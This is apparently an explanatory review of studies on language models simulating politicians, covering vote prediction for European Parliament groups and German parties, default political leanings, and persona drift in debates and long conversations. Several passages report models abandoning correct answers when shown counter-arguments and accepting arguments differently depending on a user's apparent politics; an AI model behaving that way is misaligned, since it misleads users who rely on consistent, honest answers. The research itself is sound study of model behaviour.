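ID personas overshot the real group's opposition, voting against 36 proposals when the group had opposed about 25. They never supported a proposal that ID had opposed, but they opposed seven that it had supported, including laws on violence against women, ozone-depleting substances, shipments of waste and consumer information for the green transition. Every group in the Parliament had supported the last three. The personas' other errors were missed abstentions. A far-right group may seem likely to oppose laws on women's rights and the environment, and the personas' votes appear to reflect that expectation even where it was wrong. The conservative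 biographies that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested produced the same kind of exaggeration.

These counts cover only majorities, so they could miss individual ID members whom the model wrongly had voting FOR. But they show that one explanation can't account for the errors in all three groups. A pull towards the default would explain the errors for GUE/NGL and ECR, but not why the model made ID oppose laws that ID supported and the default model very likely supported too.

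### Whether the default leaning causes the errors

At first, the group scores seem to support the idea that a group's distance from the default model determines how badly a persona fits it. Ranking the groups by how often they voted FOR gives the same order as ranking them by the persona's score: S&D, Renew, the Greens, the EPP, GUE/NGL, ECR and ID.

The match is less informative than it looks because the default model voted FOR almost every time, so a group's distance from it is nearly the same as how rarely the group votes FOR. Weighted F1 also tends to be lower for groups that split their votes more evenly or abstain more often, whatever the model's politics. A model with no political leaning and a slight tendency to vote FOR would probably produce scores in much the same order.

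The default votes may reflect that habit, or the prompts, more than politics. Llama 70B classed 67% of the speeches as favourable and 32% as opposed. When the researchers replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, Llama's default votes FOR fell from 43 to 32, although Qwen's did not change. Most of the proposals also had broad support, so almost any moderate voter would have voted FOR most of them.

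A better test needs some proposals that the left wants to pass and some that the right does. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used 48 Swiss referendums from 2021 to 2026. Progressives wanted 23 of them to pass and conservatives wanted 17, which makes it possible to separate a political leaning from a habit of voting yes or no. Grok 4.20 voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so its votes reflected a tendency to reject change rather than a political leaning.

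Only three of the 47 proposals were of the second kind, opposed by the Greens and supported by ID: rules on gene-edited plants, the Euro 7 vehicle standards and the Net Zero Industry Act. Kreutner and colleagues do not list the proposals that the default models opposed. Even if they did, three proposals would be too few to distinguish a political leaning from a general tendency to vote FOR.

Barmettler also found that models' answers to a questionnaire did not predict their votes well. On 75 policy questions, the models agreed most with Swiss left-wing parties. On the referendums, when given only a short summary of each proposal, most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. Memory of the results could explain some of this difference. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time, and if centrist parties win most often, a model that recalled the results would look centrist.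 Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the winning side on referendums held after a model's release, but the sample was small. The difference between questionnaire answers and votes still weakens any argument that uses a model's left-leaning survey answers to explain its mistakes about votes.

Evidence from other parliaments more strongly supports the idea that models have a political leaning. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote without a persona on thousands of motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The models were mostly small and older, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. The prompts stated only what each motion would do, without any arguments. In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right.

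Agreement of this kind can also come from a habit of voting FOR, if left-wing parties support more motions. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues left the text of each motion unchanged and told the model which party it came from. Naming a conservative or far-right party tended to reduce the model's support, most clearly in GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, while naming a left-wing party had weaker and less consistent effects. Since only the party's name changed, a general habit of voting FOR can't explain the difference. But this experiment measured the model's support for a party's motions, and a model that supports them less could still predict the votes of the party's members well.

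Another difficulty is the poor fit for the far left, which suggests that the default favours European integration and is not simply left-wing. Other models show a different pattern. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which also covers the European Parliament, reports better predictions for far-right groups than for far-left ones.

To show that the default leaning is a cause of the poor fit for ECR and ID, researchers would have to change only that leaning and see whether the fit improved. Kreutner and colleagues did not attempt this. They showed that the fit is worst for groups that often disagree with the default model, but not how much of this comes from politics, a tendency to vote FOR, missing knowledge or the scoring.

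### Missing votes and uninformative ones

The choice of proposals limits what the study can show about the far right in particular. The selection rule excluded every vote on the Parliament's package of migration and asylum laws, because the Parliament debated the laws jointly and none of the votes had its own press release. Migration is central to far-right politics. A model might have predicted ID's votes on migration better than its votes on ozone or waste, or it might have exaggerated ID's opposition there as well.

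Near-unanimous votes can also distort a comparison between left and right. In *Building an Archetype*, Chumacero (2026) had five chatbots predict how ideological types, such as a socialist or a conservative, would vote on proposals put to Chile's constitutional convention of 2021–2022. He then calculated how often each real member's votes matched each type's predicted votes. If a chatbot represented the right accurately, members further to the right should have agreed more often with its conservative.

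Every left-wing type passed this test when Chumacero used all the votes that a chatbot could classify. The correlation between agreement with the conservative type and a member's position on the left–right scale was 0.86 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Claude and −0.59 for Grok, which has the wrong sign. Chumacero then kept only the votes on which the chatbot had put at least two of its eight types on each side. With those votes, the correlation for the conservative type was between 0.82 and 0.88 for all five chatbots.

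The filter behind this improvement relies on the chatbots' own predictions, so it drops any vote on which a chatbot wrongly expected left and right to agree. A study of poor representation should count such errors. The correlations also measure only whether members are in the right order, not whether individual predictions are correct. A fairer filter for the European data would use the real votes, for instance by dropping the five proposals that all seven groups supported and giving the divisive ones more weight.

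### Whether newer models do better

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released in 2026. The gains from Llama 8B to Llama 70B suggest that newer models would do better on ECR and ID, since a stronger model should have more information about their parties and match members to speeches more accurately. But the ID errors are a reason for caution, because a model that follows the persona more closely might also exaggerate more.

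The defaults may have changed as well. In Barmettler's test with German summaries of the Swiss proposals, the share of yes votes ranged from 6% for Grok 4.20 to 65% for Llama 4 Maverick, and was close to half for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. None of these models voted yes nearly as often as those in the European study, though the proposals and prompts were very different. If current models no longer vote FOR by default, researchers could check whether different groups are now the hardest to represent.

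A proper repeat of the test needs votes held after the models' training data ended, because current models have probably read about the 2024 votes in training. The new votes would come from the Parliament elected in June 2024, in which ID no longer exists. The computing is manageable, since the full Llama 70B run with reasoning took about 81 hours on two H100 graphics processors. The researchers have also published their code and personas.

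## Predicting what political parties and their members will say or support

In tests of what models can report about parties, some models stated far-right parties' positions more accurately than those of the centre-right, and GPT-4o predicted the votes of members of the far-right ID group better than those of Greens. These results don't fit the explanation that personas fail when a group is far from the model's default leaning, because far-right parties would then always be the hardest for a left-leaning model to represent. But most of these tests don't ask the model to play a politician, so they are better evidence of what a model has learned about a party than of how well it can speak for one.

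### Party positions from a name or a statement

Chalkidis and Brandl tested Llama Chat, a feedback-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on parties from Germany, France and Greece. In one prompt, they named the party and its country and asked whether it would agree with a statement from the "EU and I" questionnaire. In another, they left out the name and instead gave a passage from the party's programme or public statements explaining its position. They scored answers only on agreement or disagreement, treating "tend to agree" and "completely agree" as the same, so guessing would score about 50%.

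| Group | Accuracy from the party's name | Accuracy from the party's own words |
|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 78.5% | 83.1% |
| Greens/EFA | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| S&D | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| EPP | 47.6% | 59.1% |
| ID | 67.7% | 56.0% |

Given only the name, Llama did worst on the centre-right EPP parties. It scored 20 points lower on them than on the far-right ID parties, and no better than guessing. A left-leaning default could explain why Llama scored higher on the three groups on the left, but not why it scored lower on the EPP than on ID.

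The averages are rough. Each covers two or three national parties and about 20 statements per party, so one answer changes a party's score by about five points. The ID figure combines Germany's AfD, France's National Rally and Greece's Golden Dawn.

On economic and environmental statements, Llama did worse than guessing for some centre-right parties. A model that lacked information would be right about half the time, but on economic statements Llama was right only 25.0% of the time for Germany's CDU and 28.6% for France's Republicans. On the environment, it got nothing right for either party or for New Democracy, their Greek counterpart, although the questionnaire has only two environmental statements. Llama must have relied on a wrong assumption, either by attributing to these parties the positions it takes by default or by exaggerating how right-wing they are, but the accuracy figures don't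 show which.

ID was the only group for which Llama did worse with the party's own words than with its name. National Rally's score fell from 70% to 50% and the AfD's from 70% to 60%. The researchers don't explain the fall, but Llama may have misread the passages, or the passages may have had little to do with the statement in question.

Chalkidis and Brandl themselves judged the positions of German parties to check whether some parties are inherently hard to predict. On average, they were right 75% of the time for the CDU and 90% for the Greens. Llama, when given the parties' own words, scored 54.5% for the CDU and 90.0% for the Greens. The human results support the idea that the CDU is harder to predict, but their 15-point gap is less than half of Llama's. Chalkidis and Brandl report no such check for the AfD.

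In a third test, Llama was given a passage and had to identify which of five parties from the same country it came from. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Llama correctly identified the German Greens in 68.2% of cases and both the Left and the AfD in 63.6%, but the SPD in only 36.4% and the CDU in 31.8%. The centre-right was also hard to identify in France (22.7%) and Greece (31.8%). Scores for the left are less reliable in those two countries because Llama named left-wing and social-democratic parties too often, which partly explains its 95.5% score for Greece's Syriza.

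Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that the EPP and S&D are "big tent" parties, which unite people with a wide range of views. They offer this mainly to explain why the models they fine-tuned on each group's speeches matched these two groups less well. It is a weaker explanation of the scores in the table, because Llama did far better on the parties in S&D than on those in the EPP, even though both groups are big tents.

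### Mixtral and the idea of a distinct party

*Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) ran a similar test before the 2024 European elections. It used a new questionnaire of 30 statements and covered parties from Germany, France, Italy and Spain, as well as the Europe-wide parties behind the political groups. Given only a party's name, Mixtral, a larger model from the French company Mistral AI, was right 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the Llama model from the earlier study.

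Accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across groups. Among the Europe-wide parties, Mixtral scored 96.6% for the Greens and 89.5% for ID, but 75.0% for the ECR and 66.7% for the EPP. Chalkidis concludes that the model is more accurate for "groups with distinct political leanings", such as the Greens and ID, than for the EPP, Renew and the ECR.

Kreutner and colleagues cite this paper in appendix B as earlier evidence that models represent distant groups poorly, but it gives their claim little support. Chalkidis used no personas, did not measure how close Mixtral's default answers were to each group, and found high accuracy for ID, the group with the lowest score in the best run of the vote simulation. He does warn that political biases make models represent some groups better than others, but he explains the differences between groups by how distinct a party is, not by how far it is from the model.

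Two of Mixtral's mistakes illustrate what distinctness may mean. It predicted that the CDU would tend to disagree with gender quotas, but the party tended to agree. It also predicted that Germany's Left would tend to disagree that European integration is a good thing, but the party completely agreed. Both times, the model gave the answer one might expect from a typical conservative or radical left party. A bias towards progressive, pro-European answers would have made both mistakes less likely. Chalkidis picked these answers as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

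Mixtral's average accuracy rose to 91% when the prompt included the party's own explanation of its position, which the questionnaire's experts had selected. Accuracy improved for several parties that Mixtral had predicted poorly. It rose by about 15 points for the ECR's parties, from 69.0% to 100% for the CDU, and from 86.2% to 93.1% for the AfD. Unlike in the Llama study, the prompt also gave the party's name.

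So Mixtral could represent the CDU's positions once it had the relevant facts, which suggests that it had lacked knowledge of the party. But an explanation written for a specific statement can come close to stating the answer. Web search, which provided less targeted material, helped less. It raised Mixtral's average by about three points, although the EPP's score rose from 66.7% to 81.0%. One answer that improved was about the CDU and gender quotas, after the search found reports that the party planned to introduce a quota.

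### Predicting a vote from the member's own speech

Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, studied the votes of individual members of the European Parliament. Their dataset, EuroParlVote, links about 22,000 speeches in the parliament to how the speaker then voted. The model was prompted to simulate a member and given the debate's topic and the member's speech. One version of the prompt also named the member's political group.

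The researchers left out abstentions and chose 774 votes FOR and 774 AGAINST, so a model that always predicted FOR would be right half the time. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o, the best of the five models overall, and of Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest.

| Group | GPT-4o, speech only | GPT-4o, group named | Llama 3.2, speech only | Llama 3.2, group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 75.2% | 77.4% | 47.4% | 49.0% |
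| Greens/EFA | 66.2% | 67.6% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| S&D | 88.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| Renew | 88.5% | 89.9% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| EPP | 83.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| ECR | 83.8% | 86.9% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| ID | 86.1% | 88.6% | 60.0% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o was worst at predicting the Greens, although left-leaning models should predict them well if closeness to the default were what mattered. The Greens also had the lowest or second-lowest score with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the group was named, GPT-4o scored highest for Renew and second highest for ID.

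Llama's results are much closer to those of the persona study, with high scores for S&D, Renew and the EPP and low scores for ECR, ID and GUE/NGL. Llama also predicted votes FOR much better than votes AGAINST, with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.54 when given only the speech. GPT-4o predicted both almost equally well, with scores of 0.85 and 0.83. Llama's differences between groups could therefore come from a tendency to predict FOR rather than from a political leaning.

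The test set is balanced between votes FOR and AGAINST overall, but not within each group. ECR and ID members gave 32% of the test speeches but only 14% of those in the training set, which kept the real mix of votes, probably because they cast so many of the votes AGAINST. If so, GPT-4o's high score for ID can't be the result of predicting FOR too often, though that could still have raised its score for S&D.

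These results don't show that GPT-4o can play an ID member well. The member's own speech normally reveals whether they support the proposal, so a model given that speech mostly has to understand an argument and could do well without any information about ID. In the vote simulation by Kreutner and colleagues, the model also had to work out which of the unlabelled speeches matched the member. The EuroParlVote test covers only members who spoke in the debate, and they may have clearer positions than colleagues who stayed silent.

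Naming the group is closer to a test of a persona, because it changes only the prompt's description of the member. It raised GPT-4o's scores by 2.5 points for ID and 3.2 for ECR but slightly lowered them for S&D and the EPP. It raised Gemini's score for ECR by 10.8 points and lowered Llama's by about three. The persona therefore helped the stronger models more with the right-wing groups than with the centre, although the speech accounted for most of their performance.

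When Yang, Han and Baldwin also removed the speech, accuracy fell to about 50% for both GPT-4o and Llama, and both models predicted FOR almost every time. But this prompt gave only the debate topic and the member's gender, with no name, party or political group. The test therefore shows how much the models relied on the speech, but it doesn't measure how well they would do with a party persona alone.

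The researchers suggest that far-right speeches may be easier to interpret because they are more uniform and direct, while far-left speeches may be more varied or abstract, but they did not measure this. Their examples show how a speech can mislead a model. In one, GPT-4o predicted that a member would vote AGAINST after the member called the implementation of a policy "disappointing and slow" but urged colleagues to move forward. The member voted FOR. A green politician who supports a law but complains that it is too weak could easily cause the same mistake.

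*ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined the explanations that three models gave for wrong predictions about ECR and ID members. Most often, the models inferred the vote from a keyword, linking "national sovereignty" with AGAINST and "climate" with FOR. They also mistook outright opposition for a wish to improve the proposal, and some predicted FOR after saying they were unsure. If these explanations are accurate, many of the errors came from misreading language, which can happen without the model favouring one side.

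Translation also lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy, from 84.2% with the original speeches to 76.4% with versions from Google Translate. Kreutner and colleagues also used Google Translate, so their models may have missed arguments that were clear in the original language.

### Playing German party leaders

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) had models answer as named politicians without any speech to guide them. The 418 statements came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before elections, and covered ten state elections and one federal election. Parties and models answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". A model's answer scored 1 if it matched the party's, 0 if it was the opposite, and 0.5 if only one of the two was neutral.

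The six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. With no persona, each agreed least with the AfD, at 37% to 44%. GPT-4o had the lowest agreement with the party, at 36.7%, compared with 73.5% for the Greens. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) found a similar pattern for the Wahl-O-Mat of the 2025 federal election. On average, the models it tested agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time and with right-wing parties about 30% of the time.

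For the persona test, the prompt gave a parliamentary leader's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. The table compares the detailed results available for ChatGPT-3.5 with those from the two tests of party knowledge, in which the model only had to say where the party stood.

| Party | ChatGPT-3.5, no persona | ChatGPT-3.5 as the party's leader | Llama 2, party named | Mixtral, party named |
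|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 65.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| SPD | 61.6% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 82.8% |
| FDP | 53.3% | 61.0% | – | 70.0% |
| CDU/CSU | 54.7% | 67.8% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| AfD | 43.3% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The AfD persona had the poorest fit, yet Mixtral reported the AfD's positions more accurately than those of any other German party except the Greens. The models, questionnaires and scoring scales differ, so only the order of the parties is worth comparing. The two orders suggest that a model may be able to report a party's positions accurately and still fail to adopt them when told to answer as the party's leader.

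When ChatGPT-3.5 played Alice Weidel, the AfD's leader, its answers scored 55.9% for agreement with the AfD. That is little better than answering "neutral" to everything, which would score at least 50% because a neutral answer earns half a point against any firm position. ChatGPT-3.5's answers were closer to the CDU/CSU (63.8%) and the FDP (63.7%) than to Weidel's own party.

The AfD persona improved the model's fit by 12.7 points, almost as much as the CDU/CSU persona (13.1) and far more than the Greens persona (6.5). This narrowed the difference in fit between the Greens and the AfD from 20 points to 14. The AfD still came last because it had started so far behind, so the model looks as if it moved in the right direction but stopped too soon.

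Weidel was not the only politician whose persona matched another party best. When ChatGPT-3.5 played the leader of the SPD or the Left, its answers were closer to the Greens' than to those of the leader's own party. Its default answers were also closest to the Greens', so the default may have influenced these personas too. Alternatively, the model may have learned what left-wing or right-wing politicians generally say, but not enough about how neighbouring parties differ.

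Batzner and colleagues expected a model to adopt a politician's views fully when told "You are" that person, and only partly when the user claimed "I am" that person. But the difference was small. The AfD score was 55.9% with the first wording and 54.6% with the second, and the second wording gave the better fit for the Greens. ChatGPT-3.5 may therefore have been adjusting to a political context in both cases, and the instruction to play a role may have added little. This makes a poor score in this test weaker evidence of what a model could do if the prompt explained the role more clearly.

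Many people already use chatbots that play politicians. The most popular Weidel bot on Character.ai, a site for chatting with artificial characters, had 152,400 interactions by April 2025. In the 2025 version of *GermanPartiesQA*, the bot's answers matched the AfD's positions only 58% of the time.

### Leaning, knowledge and the form of the task

Models' default political leanings explain the German persona results better than they explain the results of the party-knowledge tests. ChatGPT-3.5 agreed least with the AfD by default and also represented it least accurately when given a persona. But in the knowledge tests, Mixtral was more accurate about the AfD than about the CDU, although all the models with published defaults on the German questionnaire were further from the AfD than from the CDU. A leaning could affect role-play without affecting what a model can report about a party, so the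 two kinds of test should be interpreted separately.

Missing knowledge is the best-supported explanation for the centre-right and the ECR, because accuracy rose when Mixtral received relevant information. It is less convincing for the AfD personas. In the 2025 version of *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner and colleagues also tested whether the six models could state the parties' real positions, and reported that accuracy was particularly low for centrist parties. If missing knowledge were the main problem for personas too, the centrist parties should have had the poorest fit, but with ChatGPT-3.5 the AfD did.

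Mixed positions probably make some parties harder to predict, as the human check on the CDU suggests. It is hard to say in advance which parties these are. Chalkidis calls ID distinct and the ECR less so, but doesn't measure distinctness separately from the model's accuracy. The explanation therefore risks being circular, because any party that a model predicts well can be called distinct. A researcher could avoid this by calculating how many of a party's answers follow from its left–right position alone. Counting the different views among a party's members would work less well, because these questionnaires ask only for the party's official answer.

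The form of the task can reverse which group models represent better. In the vote simulation by Kreutner and colleagues, personas matched the EPP's votes much better than ID's, while Llama 2 and Mixtral, given only a party's name, did better on ID than on the EPP. A tendency to vote FOR raises the EPP's score in the simulation, but a tendency to agree helps much less on questionnaires, whose statements are meant to distinguish the parties.

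A model whose default answers are far from a party's positions is not necessarily hard to steer. Of the three models that Batzner and colleagues compared, GPT-4o had the default answers furthest from the AfD, yet it and Cohere's Command R+ adapted more to political personas than Claude 3 Sonnet did. Starting further away left GPT-4o more room to move, which may account for some of its advantage. Batzner and colleagues point out that developers may have added safeguards that limit role-play for certain political positions. Such safeguards could make a model adapt less to a persona, whatever the model's own leaning.

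## Whether a simulated politician keeps a position under counter-arguments

A persona that gives the right answer at first may change it when given a counter-argument. Kreutner and colleagues tested this in their simulation of the European Parliament by reversing the arguments in the debates. They concluded that models have difficulty maintaining the views of politicians who vote very differently from the default model.

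### The reversed speeches

The experiment began as a check on whether the prompts led the models to vote FOR too often, since most of the speeches in them supported the proposal. The researchers had Llama 70B rewrite every speech to take the opposite stance, using only arguments and information from the original. One speaker had welcomed a law on repairing goods because it would save people money. In the rewritten speech, the speaker worries that the law's longer warranties will be hard on small repair firms. Three volunteers read one rewritten speech for each of the 47 proposals and judged, by majority vote, that 43 argued the opposite of the original.

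The personas stayed the same, and the researchers still scored the predictions against the real votes. When Llama 70B voted without reasoning first, its weighted F1 fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The score of a model that followed the balance of the debate would have fallen much further. S&D, Renew and Green personas voted almost as before, while GUE/NGL, ECR and ID personas voted AGAINST significantly more often.

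Llama 8B, which did reason first, produced a more surprising result. The table shows the median share of each group's votes that switched.

| Group | AGAINST to FOR | FOR to AGAINST |
|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 0% | 6.1% |
| S&D | 0% | 0% |
| Greens/EFA | 0% | 1.5% |
| Renew | 0% | 2.2% |
| EPP | 0% | 4.8% |
| ECR | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| ID | 14.3% | 14.9% |

Most of the speeches now opposed the proposals, so any model that gives some weight to the debate would oppose more of them. This explains the switches from FOR to AGAINST, but not why ID personas gave up their opposition about as often as their support, even though the debate had usually become more opposed to the proposal. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that models have trouble playing such personas, so they easily abandon the role when given different arguments.

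### Other reasons for a switch

Some of the zeros in the table mean little. S&D personas rarely voted AGAINST at first, so hardly any could switch to FOR. Nearly all of them could have switched from FOR to AGAINST, though, and the median for that switch is also zero. Fewer ID personas voted FOR at first, so the group's 14.9% understates how readily they switched to AGAINST. If half of them voted FOR at first, about 30% of that half switched.

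A more serious problem is that the models sometimes vote differently when given the same prompt again. Random variation produces similar numbers of switches in both directions in a group that is fairly evenly split, which is the pattern for ID, and few switches in a group that nearly always votes FOR. Kreutner and colleagues don't report how often each group's votes change when the speeches stay the same, so it is unclear how much of the 14.3% is a response to the new arguments. Random variation is a poor explanation for Llama 70B's results, because its personas at both ends of the spectrum moved mostly in one direction.

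The prompt's design may also have encouraged switching. The researchers used speeches by each group's representative because members tend to adopt positions worked out by their group's policy experts. A persona that recognised its own group's speech from the themes and followed it would therefore switch when the position in the speech was changed. For ID, which opposed most proposals, that would often mean a switch to FOR. But S&D personas should then have switched to opposing proposals when their own group's speeches did so, and they mostly didn't.

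A real politician might also change position after hearing a reversed debate. The model's only information about a proposal is its title and the speeches, so reversing the speeches changes what the law appears to do. Someone who opposed a law as a burden on small firms could reasonably support it after hearing that it would help them. The scoring treats such a switch as an error because the real member voted on the real law. Some reversed debates were also far from anything a parliament would hear. Kreutner and colleagues warn that a speech for banning products made with forced labour can turn into one that presents forced labour as economically responsible.

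Whether personas changed their votes also depended on the subject. Personas from all three left-wing groups kept supporting proposals from the committees on employment and on women's rights, although most of the reversed speeches opposed those proposals. Renew, EPP, ECR and ID personas were more likely to change their votes on them. GUE/NGL personas changed more often on foreign affairs. A persona may keep its position where its party label strongly suggests an answer, but the evidence is limited because only one of the 47 proposals came from the employment committee and three from the women's rights committee.

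### Length, style and the side an argument supports

Kreutner and colleagues name speech length and other differences of style as possible confounders. Research on models without political personas gives little reason to think that length alone explains the result. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models that had answered a question correctly then read an argument for a different answer. On average, they changed their answer 48–50% of the time, whatever the argument's length. Longer arguments did raise the rate by up to 10.5 percentage points in some models and lower it by up to 3.8 in others.

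The content and tone of an argument seem to matter more. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded models more often. Yet a casual rebuttal, the "Sure Rebuttal", worked in 84.5% of cases, compared with 56.1% for a full rebuttal. If Llama's rewritten speeches sounded more certain than the originals, that could have caused some of the switches.

The political direction of an argument has a large effect on whether a model accepts it. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models, without personas, in debates with simulated users over the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. After five exchanges, the models accepted or reinforced the user's argument 68.4% of the time when it supported the progressive side and 26.7% when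 it supported the conservative side. Success rates varied much less between emotional appeals, factual arguments and rhetorical questions.

The models responded differently to the same position depending on the user's apparent politics. They accepted arguments for a conservative position 37.0% of the time from left-wing users and 10.8% of the time from radical-right users. Many of the reversed speeches combined arguments and positions in a similar way, because a Green speech rewritten to oppose a law still used the Green speaker's material.

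These findings suggest another reason why personas might switch unevenly. Models accept progressive arguments easily but tend to reject conservative ones, so a right-wing persona, which faces progressive counter-arguments, could switch more often than a left-wing one even if the model held both roles equally firmly. The default leaning would still be the cause, but it would act through the model's judgement of the arguments. This explanation fits ECR and ID better than GUE/NGL, whose personas also moved towards opposition. One could test it by giving both kinds of persona arguments that models without a persona are equally likely to accept.

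### Debates that drift towards the model's own view

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured personas' views throughout simulated debates. In each debate, one of 40 Republican personas, one of 40 Democratic personas and a default agent with no assigned politics discussed gun violence, racism, climate change or illegal immigration. After each round, the agents rated how serious the problem was. The ratings did not enter the conversation, so no agent could see its own earlier answers or anyone else's.

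The default agent barely changed its position, while the Republican and the Democrat both moved towards it, mostly in the first round. On every subject except immigration, the default agent started close to the Democrat, so the Republican moved much further. On immigration, the default agent favoured neither side, and the other two met near the middle.

Two simulated Republicans who debated each other also became more moderate, as did two simulated Democrats, so compromise between opponents could explain only part of this. Real people often do the reverse. When Sara Hobolt and colleagues (2023) had Labour and Conservative supporters in England discuss government policy in like-minded groups, the discussions made them more polarised.

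Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the model's leaning was responsible by changing it. They asked a Republican persona 100 political questions 20 times each, trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers, and reran the debates with the original background stories. All three agents now rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on a Democratic persona's answers had the opposite effect.

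This is better evidence of a cause than the European Parliament study offers, because the prompts stayed the same and only the model changed. However, training a model on Republican answers may make every persona start out more Republican, which is different from pulling it in that direction during a debate. In the version with the most trainable parameters, training lowered the default agent's final rating of racism from 8.4 to 1.9 out of 10, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 48.6%. Some of the Democrats' movement might therefore have happened because the model had become worse at following its instructions.

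Later studies found similar drift. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents moved towards the centre while Democratic and neutral ones stayed fairly constant. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), all the political coalitions moved towards neutral opinions. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), which used moral questions, had more mixed results. Libertarian-left personas were especially good at keeping their positions, and authoritarian-right ones did poorly. But libertarian-right personas could also win others over without giving up their own view, so being on the right did not by itself make a persona abandon its position.

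### Movement without any counter-argument

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reused the debate method of Taubenfeld and colleagues on six models, most of them much newer than those in the original study, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models played ordinary Koreans discussing environmental and family policy in groups of six, usually with three on each side. Over three rounds, 35–50% of the personas changed sides.

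The researchers then repeated the discussions with each agent seeing only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the groups ended up divided in almost the same way as before. Asking the survey question again without discussion changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers, and between 5% and 30% across the models. A persona that changes sides in a debate may therefore not have been persuaded by anyone. The reversed-speech experiment has no such comparison.

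A group's starting opinions had little influence on where it finished. On six of seven questions, groups finished close together whether they began unanimous on either side or evenly split, and they finished on the side that most of the personas had chosen when surveyed alone. This fits the idea that a model returns to a preferred answer, although these questions were not simple choices between left and right. One was whether penalties or voluntary efforts should come first in solving environmental problems.

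A one-line reminder of the agent's starting position sharply reduced the movement in every model. The simulated Republicans in the 2024 debates drifted even though they received their background story before every reply. This difference may be because newer models are better at keeping to a stated position, or because a single direct sentence works better than a long story. *DEBATE* (2025) found that groups simulated with GPT-4o mini converged about twice as much when each agent's initial opinion was removed from its memory. Reminding agents of their starting position would defeat the purpose of a study that predicts votes, because it would tell the model the answer.

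Jang and colleagues also compared their agents with real people. In 2017, a South Korean panel spent three days discussing whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for finishing them went from 59.3% to 59.2%. Agents built from real survey records moved by up to 18 points in a much shorter discussion, and all six models ended with a majority against finishing the reactors. *DEBATE* found that disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 in 20 human groups and by 0.33 in groups simulated with Llama 3.1 8B. Neither result shows that real people change their minds less, because the panel's steady total could hide members who switched in opposite directions, and in *DEBATE* the average private opinion moved further among people (−0.36) than in the simulation (+0.14).

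### Personas that fade over long conversations

In the Parliament simulation, models cast one vote at a time, so their personas have little time to fade. Staying in character is harder for a chatbot that plays a politician for an hour. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. The models increasingly lost the characters' knowledge and style, and their answers to a personality questionnaire came to resemble those of the same model with no persona. The persona was still in the prompt, because the conversations fitted easily within the length of text the models could process. Larger models lost less, but the main features of the effect remained.

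The models drifted out of character faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when users asked the characters about themselves. A model simulating a politician may therefore stay in character longer when interviewed about the politician's beliefs than when asked to draft amendments.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who told a friend about their school day. Over 28 turns, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a general reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Instructions that named the behaviour the model no longer showed slowed it by 87%, but nothing stopped it.

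These results may not fully apply to votes. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still described their persona correctly when asked directly, even as their spontaneous behaviour drifted. A simulated politician might similarly start to talk like an assistant but still vote with its party. Models also drift from their default assistant character, so it is not a fixed point to which every persona returns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity and found that, with no persona set, they stayed close to this character in conversations about coding and writing but moved well away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

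### A persona's voice and its values

A model can also sound like a character from the start without adopting the character's values. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built Personascope, a set of 30 tests that measure the two separately. One score measures how fully the model identifies with the persona, including when a user tells it to step out of character. The other, called value drift, mostly measures whether the persona makes the model more willing to cause harm.

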